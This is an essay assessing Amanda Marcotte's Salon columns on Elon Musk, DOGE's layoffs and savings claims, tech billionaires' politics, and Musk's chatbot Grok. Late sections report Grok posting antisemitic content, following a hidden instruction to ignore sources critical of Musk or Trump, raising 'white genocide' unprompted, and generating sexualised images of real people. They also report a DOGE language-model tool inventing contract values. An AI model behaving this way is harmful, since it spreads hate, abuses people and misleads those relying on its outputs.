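In February agencies dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees. Judges in California and Maryland ordered the government to rehire thousands of them, but higher courts suspended both orders in April. In September the California judge ruled that the dismissals had been illegal but did not order reinstatement because too much had changed. The Supreme Court had meanwhile let DOGE see Social Security records and let agencies continue planning large layoffs. The courts slowed DOGE but rarely stopped it for long. The White House told ProPublica that Musk's team was complying fully with federal law.

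About 317,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and 68,000 joined it, a net cut of roughly a tenth. Some of those who left would have retired or resigned anyway.

The savings are another matter. Musk and DOGE gave these figures:

- **October 2024:** at least $2 trillion, which Musk offered as a target at a Trump rally.
- **January 2025:** $2 trillion at best, with a "good shot" at $1 trillion.
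- **April 2025:** $160 billion saved so far, a figure that Goddard (2025), in *Elon Musk Bids Farewell, Sort Of*, compared unfavourably with the original projections.
- **October 2025:** $214 billion, according to DOGE's website.

Reporters could confirm only a small part of the savings DOGE claimed. Politico examined $32.7 billion of claimed savings from cancelled contracts and found about $1.4 billion. DOGE had often counted the maximum a contract could cost, even when the agency was unlikely to spend that much. The New York Times concluded in December 2025 that the 13 largest items on DOGE's list were all wrong. A senior DOGE official said on Fox News that the team had stopped an $830 million contract for an online survey, but CBS News "found no evidence" of it, according to the blog The Daily Howler (2025). Total federal spending rose to about $7 trillion in the 2025 budget year.

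Marcotte was right about salaries. If the government pays about $130,000 a year in wages and benefits for each job, a net cut of 250,000 jobs saves a little over $30 billion a year, which is less than half of one per cent of federal spending.

DOGE's defenders have a better case than these numbers suggest. The government wastes money on a large scale, and its own auditors estimated $162 billion in improper payments in 2024. Most federal spending goes on pensions, health care, defence and interest, which only Congress can cut substantially, and Congress seldom wants to. On this view, DOGE quickly did what an outsider could, before the agencies could organise against it. It shrank the workforce faster than any recent president had, and those savings recur every year. In July 2025 Congress also cancelled $9 billion of spending, mostly on foreign aid. Reason praised DOGE for "some admirable digitization"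 and for drawing attention to waste at USAID, though its writer thought it silly to claim that Musk had really trimmed the budget. Musk complained that DOGE had become a "scapegoat" for government cuts (Gerut (2025), in *Elon Musk just had his last day with DOGE*). His complaint is partly fair, because agency heads and the White House made many of the decisions.

This case supports the attempt better than it supports DOGE's methods, since DOGE published savings that did not exist and agencies had to rehire some of the people they had dismissed. The aid cuts also did harm that does not appear in a budget. Marcotte accused Musk of shrugging off reports that the cuts were killing people. A study in the *Lancet* projected 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued. That figure is a model forecast, but even a small fraction of those deaths would outweigh the money saved.

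### The unconvincing martyr

By March 2025 people were protesting outside Tesla showrooms, and a few had set cars on fire. Musk told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that he had never done anything harmful and that "larger forces" were behind the attacks. On 20 March Marcotte argued that he was failing to become a "MAGA martyr", someone the right rallies around because liberals hate him. She thought he was too rich, charmless and self-pitying for the part. Her evidence was a mixture:

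- In January Musk had made a gesture at a Trump rally that she found indistinguishable from a Nazi salute. Liberals were outraged, but few on the right copied it in solidarity.
- In 2022 the audience booed him when he joined the comedian Dave Chappelle on stage.
- Tesla's share price was falling, and owners were trying to sell their cars.
- Crowds at town-hall meetings jeered Republican congressmen who defended him.
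- Users of a Reddit forum for Joe Rogan's fans were mocking both Rogan and Musk.
- Trump's approval ratings were falling, particularly on the economy.

Musk rejected the comparison with a Nazi salute, and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, called the gesture awkward. Marcotte also quoted him as saying that the "fundamental weakness of Western civilization is empathy". The quote is accurate, but she left out that he said in the same conversation that he believed in empathy and that people should care about others.

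Most of Marcotte's evidence that Musk repelled Trump's supporters concerns people who were never likely to support him. Town halls attract constituents who are already angry, and nobody knows how many users of a Rogan forum vote Republican. Polls give clearer evidence that Musk was unpopular overall but popular among Republicans. In an NBC News poll that month, 51% of voters viewed him negatively and 39% positively, but Pew had found shortly before that 73% of Republicans and Republican-leaning adults viewed him favourably.

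Marcotte's claims about Tesla were better supported. Its sales fell 13% in the first quarter of 2025. Some of the drop came from the company changing over its best-selling model, but economists at Yale later estimated that Tesla would have sold at least a million more cars in the United States between October 2022 and April 2025 without Musk's politics. Marcotte was also right that Trump's rating on the economy was falling. She attributed much of that to Musk, although Trump's new tariffs were an equally obvious cause.

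### Leaving Washington

At the end of May, Musk announced that he was leaving the government. In *Elon Musk claims he's leaving politics*, Marcotte (2025) told readers not to believe it. She wrote that reports of his departure in early April and again in early May had each helped to calm Tesla's investors. She predicted "with confidence" that he would sneak back into the White House because he could not live without the attention.

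The April episode fits Marcotte's account badly. Tesla's shares surged on the report that Musk would soon leave, but he then denied it, as Fortune (2025) reported, which is an odd thing to do if he wanted to reassure investors. There was also a simpler reason for the timing in May, as his 130-day limit as a special government employee had just run out, according to The Guardian. In Marcotte's favour, Trump said that it would be Musk's last day, "but not really" (*Musk Leaves Washington Behind but With Powerful Friends in Place*).

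Within a week Musk was calling Trump's tax and spending bill a "disgusting abomination", and on 5 June the two men insulted each other in public all day. Marcotte wrote that she had been right about his return to politics but admitted she had "no idea" he would return by attacking Trump. She thought his talk about government spending was a cover for protecting the electric-car subsidies that the bill would end. Subsidies may well have been part of his motive, but Musk wrote that day that Republicans should keep the cuts to electric-car incentives and remove the other spending, and he had said in 2024 that ending subsidies would help Tesla against its rivals. He also had an honest reason to dislike the bill, because he had just spent four months trying to cut spending and it would add trillions to the national debt.

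She argued more broadly that the quarrel exposed a "fragile" coalition. Musk's secular young admirers wanted money for technology and clean energy, while the Christian right distrusted them and wanted to protect Social Security and Medicare. Raw Story's *Musk just exposed 'fragile' MAGA's weakness* reported that she thought Trump's opponents could "exploit" the split. The difference she described is real, but it did not divide many voters in June 2025. When YouGov asked Republicans whose side they took, 71% chose Trump and 6% chose Musk. Congress passed the bill, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

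The poll supports a narrower version of her March column. Republicans liked Musk well enough while he was working for Trump, but very few would side with him against Trump. Mounk, in *The End of Silicon Politics*, called Musk "politically homeless" and thought it highly unrealistic that someone so unpopular could found a successful party. Musk announced one in July and had dropped it by the autumn. He had already expressed regret for some of his posts about Trump, and in November he returned to the White House as a guest at a dinner for the Saudi crown prince. Marcotte had predicted a return, though by the end of the year he still had no job there.

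## Tech billionaires as a political class and Musk's AI claims, 2024 to 2026

At Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Musk sat with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, in front of most of the incoming cabinet. Many commentators took the seating as proof that tech billionaires had become a political class, a group with shared interests that uses its money, platforms and public office to advance them.

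Marcotte's columns on the Twitter takeover, the 2024 campaign and DOGE mostly explain Musk as an individual. When she did place him in a group, in June 2025, she grouped him with his secular young admirers, not with other billionaires. The columns therefore contain no theory of tech billionaires as a class, but they offer several explanations of Musk, some of which apply to his peers better than others do.

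### What might unite them

In 2024 Marcotte connected Musk's politics with men's anger at women who no longer cared what men thought. Other tech billionaires have voiced similar attitudes. Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, wrote in 2009 that giving women the vote had helped make "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron, though he later added that he didn't want to disenfranchise anyone. Zuckerberg told Joe Rogan in January 2025 that companies needed more "masculine energy". But Thiel had held his opinions for 15 years when Silicon Valley's turn to Trump became news, and Zuckerberg aired his two months after Trump won. Views about women may help explain why these men were comfortable with Trump, but they don't explain why several of them turned to him when they did.

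Marcotte also stressed that Musk's companies needed subsidies. Marc Andreessen, who runs the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz with Ben Horowitz, instead mainly wanted the government to leave his investments alone. In a 2023 manifesto quoted in The New Republic's *How the Tech World Turned Evil*, he called preventing life-saving AI "a form of murder" and listed "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the ideas he was fighting. When he and Horowitz explained their support for Trump in July 2024, they complained about Biden's policies on cryptocurrency and AI, and about his proposal to tax the very rich on gains in the value of assets they had not sold. Andreessen's explanation is easier to believe because it is unflattering to say he changed sides partly over a tax on his own fortune.

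A survey from well before the turn supports it too. In 2017 the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra, with the journalist Gregory Ferenstein, questioned more than 600 technology founders and executives. Most were liberal on social issues and even favoured higher taxes on the rich, but they were much more hostile to regulation than other Democrats, particularly to rules protecting workers from dismissal. On this account, Democrats became keener on regulating technology, and some founders who had always disliked regulation left the party without needing to change their opinions much. But few of the people surveyed were billionaires, and their support for higher taxes fits poorly with Andreessen's complaint.

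The economist Paul Krugman prefers an explanation closer to Marcotte's. In *Enshittification and the Bitterness of Billionaire Bros*, he quoted the political scientist Henry Farrell, who said that the American press had treated technology executives with something like worship until about 2015 or 2016. Krugman thought their rage at losing that aura was real, and that it mattered only because they were so rich and money had so much influence in politics. Some of them may well feel this way, but the admiration faded eight years before most of the donations, so wounded pride alone doesn't explain the timing. Biden's regulators are the obvious candidate for a more recent cause.

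Caution is a simpler explanation for Zuckerberg and Bezos, neither of whom endorsed Trump in 2024. Both had particular reasons to be careful. Trump had written that summer that Zuckerberg would spend the rest of his life in prison if he interfered in the election, and Bezos owns a rocket company that competes for federal contracts. After Trump won, Meta and Amazon each gave $1 million to his inauguration, but companies often give to whoever has won. The two men's presence on the platform is therefore poor evidence of a shared ideology.

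### Donations and disagreements

The tech donors' contributions look rather lopsided, and without Musk they would have been a fairly ordinary group of rich donors. Andreessen, once a prominent fundraiser for Democrats, spent $5.5 million to elect Trump in 2024, according to The New Republic. Musk spent about fifty times as much. The New York Review of Books reported in September 2024 that Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, had given $300,000, and that the investor David Sacks had raised $12 million at a dinner in his San Francisco home. Thiel had spent $15 million on JD Vance's Senate campaign in 2022 but gave nothing to Trump's campaign in 2024.

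Other technology billionaires backed Democrats. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz each gave millions, and the New York Times reported that Bill Gates had given about $50 million to a non-profit group supporting Harris. Such groups do not have to name their donors, so public records do not show some of the money on both sides. Horowitz announced his support for Trump in July, but told his staff in October that he would also give money to help Harris, who was a friend.

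The New York Review of Books was sceptical of coverage that described all this as a political realignment of Silicon Valley, and the records mostly support that scepticism. They show a faction of investors and founders, including one very large donor.

Members of that faction also quarrel. In his 2023 Guardian essay *‘We will coup whoever we want!’*, Rushkoff recalled that Musk had challenged Zuckerberg to "a cage match" when Meta was preparing a rival to Twitter. The fight never took place, but the two men were competing for the same users and advertisers. The faction's differences over AI are more serious. In August 2024 Musk supported a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. Andreessen's firm campaigned against it, and the governor vetoed it. The industry was still divided before the 2026 midterms. Andreessen Horowitz and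 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into a political group opposed to strict state AI laws, while the AI company Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wanted more regulation.

What they got from Trump's government was mixed as well:

- **Gains:** Trump made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Regulators dropped their case against Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.
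- **Losses:** Trump imposed tariffs that Musk openly opposed, and a $100,000 fee on new visas for the skilled foreign workers whom technology companies hire in large numbers. The government also took Meta to trial for monopoly, though Meta won.

Tech billionaires seem to have lobbied successfully on subjects few other Trump voters cared about and lost where the rest of the movement had strong opinions. That fits the split Marcotte described in June 2025, between the technology wing of Trump's coalition and everyone else in it, better than it fits the idea of a ruling class, which would presumably have stopped the visa fee.

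Vance does not fit either view neatly. Thiel helped him start a career in technology investment and later paid for much of his entry into politics, which helped him get into the Senate. But the money did not secure his agreement on everything. In 2024 Vance praised Lina Khan, Biden's competition regulator, whom many technology investors detested.

### AI at DOGE

DOGE is the strongest example of technology owners using public office as well as money, and Andreessen helped Musk recruit for it. Its staff also tried to use AI to speed up government work. ProPublica described one attempt at the Department of Veterans Affairs in 2025. A DOGE engineer wrote a program that used a language model to assess, from the opening pages of each contract, whether the department could do without it. The model labelled more than 2,000 contracts "munchable", meaning the department could cancel them. Its output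 also included made-up values, listing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth only thousands.

The engineer admitted the program had made mistakes and said people were supposed to check its results. The department said staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. The mistakes came largely from how the engineer had set up the task. The model received only part of each document and little information about what the department could do for itself, so even a very capable system would have had to guess.

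Marcotte's December 2024 column on DOGE appeared before any of this happened.

### Musk's claims for Grok

Marcotte's columns on Twitter, the campaign and DOGE are not about Musk's AI company, xAI, his warnings that AI could wipe out humanity, or longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority. Musk has called a well-known book on longtermism "a close match for my philosophy". These columns are a small part of what she wrote for Salon, so they don't show that she ignored AI. Her opinion of the technology can't be inferred from her dislike of Musk, because many people who dislike him share his fear of AI, while many others think the fear is marketing.

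Salon covered Musk's chatbot, Grok, which is built into X. In July 2025 its newsletter ran an item, *Grok goes Goebbels*, in a mocking style that a reader could easily take for Marcotte's. It had no byline, so it can't be attributed to her, but the episode it described is still a good test of Musk's claims about his products.

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that by the following Tuesday Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler", a name from a video game. Grok also posted antisemitic remarks and attacked a woman it claimed to have identified from a screenshot. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please".

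That explanation leaves out a change xAI had just made to Grok's standing instructions, which a chatbot of this kind receives from its developer along with each user's message and follows. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that over the holiday weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Some users were certainly trying to provoke Grok, but users had been doing that for months, so eagerness to please doesn't explain why it gave way that week. A few days later xAI apologised and blamed a faulty update that had made Grok echo extremist posts on X for 16 hours.

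Salon's newsletter also went too far in saying that the change "almost certainly" came from new racist material in Grok's training data. Retraining a model is slow, but a developer can change its instructions in minutes, and the published instructions and xAI's account both point to a quick change of instructions. Czopek thought the training probably contributed too, which is reasonable, since a model must have learned antisemitic ideas before it can repeat them. The newsletter also argued that artificial intelligence "does not exist" because nobody had built a conscious machine, but whether a chatbot is conscious is a separate question from what it can do.

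Musk had a better case about what Grok could do. The day after the "MechaHitler" posts, xAI released Grok 4, and Musk wrote that it was the first AI he had seen solve hard engineering problems whose answers were not in any book or on the internet. Nobody else can check his experience, but Grok 4 led several independent tests when it came out. Its technical ability did not prevent bigoted answers, though. Asked that same day to name in one word the group most responsible for mass migration to the West, it answered "Jews", according to The Intercept (2025).

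Musk's claims about honesty have held up worse. In February 2025 xAI advertised Grok-3 as "maximally truth-seeking", as CJR's *On Musk, Grok, and the Press* noted. Within days users discovered that its instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, when people on X were regularly asking Grok to settle their arguments, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer covered the episode in *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change and started publishing Grok's instructions, which allowed reporters to see what the company had altered in July.

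The next scandal began in late December 2025, when users started asking Grok to undress women and children in real photographs, and it posted many of the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million at least. X eventually restricted the feature. Moderators on the old Twitter dealt with abuse that users had made themselves, but Musk's company was now both producing the images and deciding whether to remove them.

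Musk's AI company, xAI, bought X in March 2025. Investors valued xAI at $80 billion at the time, although it had reported only $100 million in revenue the year before, according to AllSides' *Musk Built the MAGA Chatbot of His Dreams* (2025). In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, and X with it. SpaceX can use posts on X to train and promote Grok, so X depends even less on advertising income to survive than it did when Marcotte predicted it would fail.

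### Marcotte's subjects in 2026

In the spring of 2025, Marcotte wrote two columns about Musk in little more than a week. Between 6 March and 14 April 2026, she published twelve issues of her newsletter, *Standing Room Only*, and none of their titles mentions Musk, another technology billionaire or AI. She wrote instead about Trump's war with Iran, quarrels among MAGA women and the appeal of gym selfies.

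Three of the twelve were about Vance, by then vice president. Their titles refer to his losses, his talk of demons and his standing as an "alpha male", but not to the investors who funded his rise. The titles suggest that she was still more interested in masculinity and religion than in money, though a title is weak evidence of what a column contains. Her columns on Salon's front page that spring had similar themes. One accused the Christian right of hijacking the country's 250th anniversary, and another called a revival tour by the conservative youth group Turning Point USA a disaster.

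On 7 October, a month before the magazine closed, its morning newsletter was titled *Super intelligence is super stupid* (Farah, 2026) and listed a new column by Marcotte first among the day's stories. The column was about Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and his "holy war on 'weirdos'".
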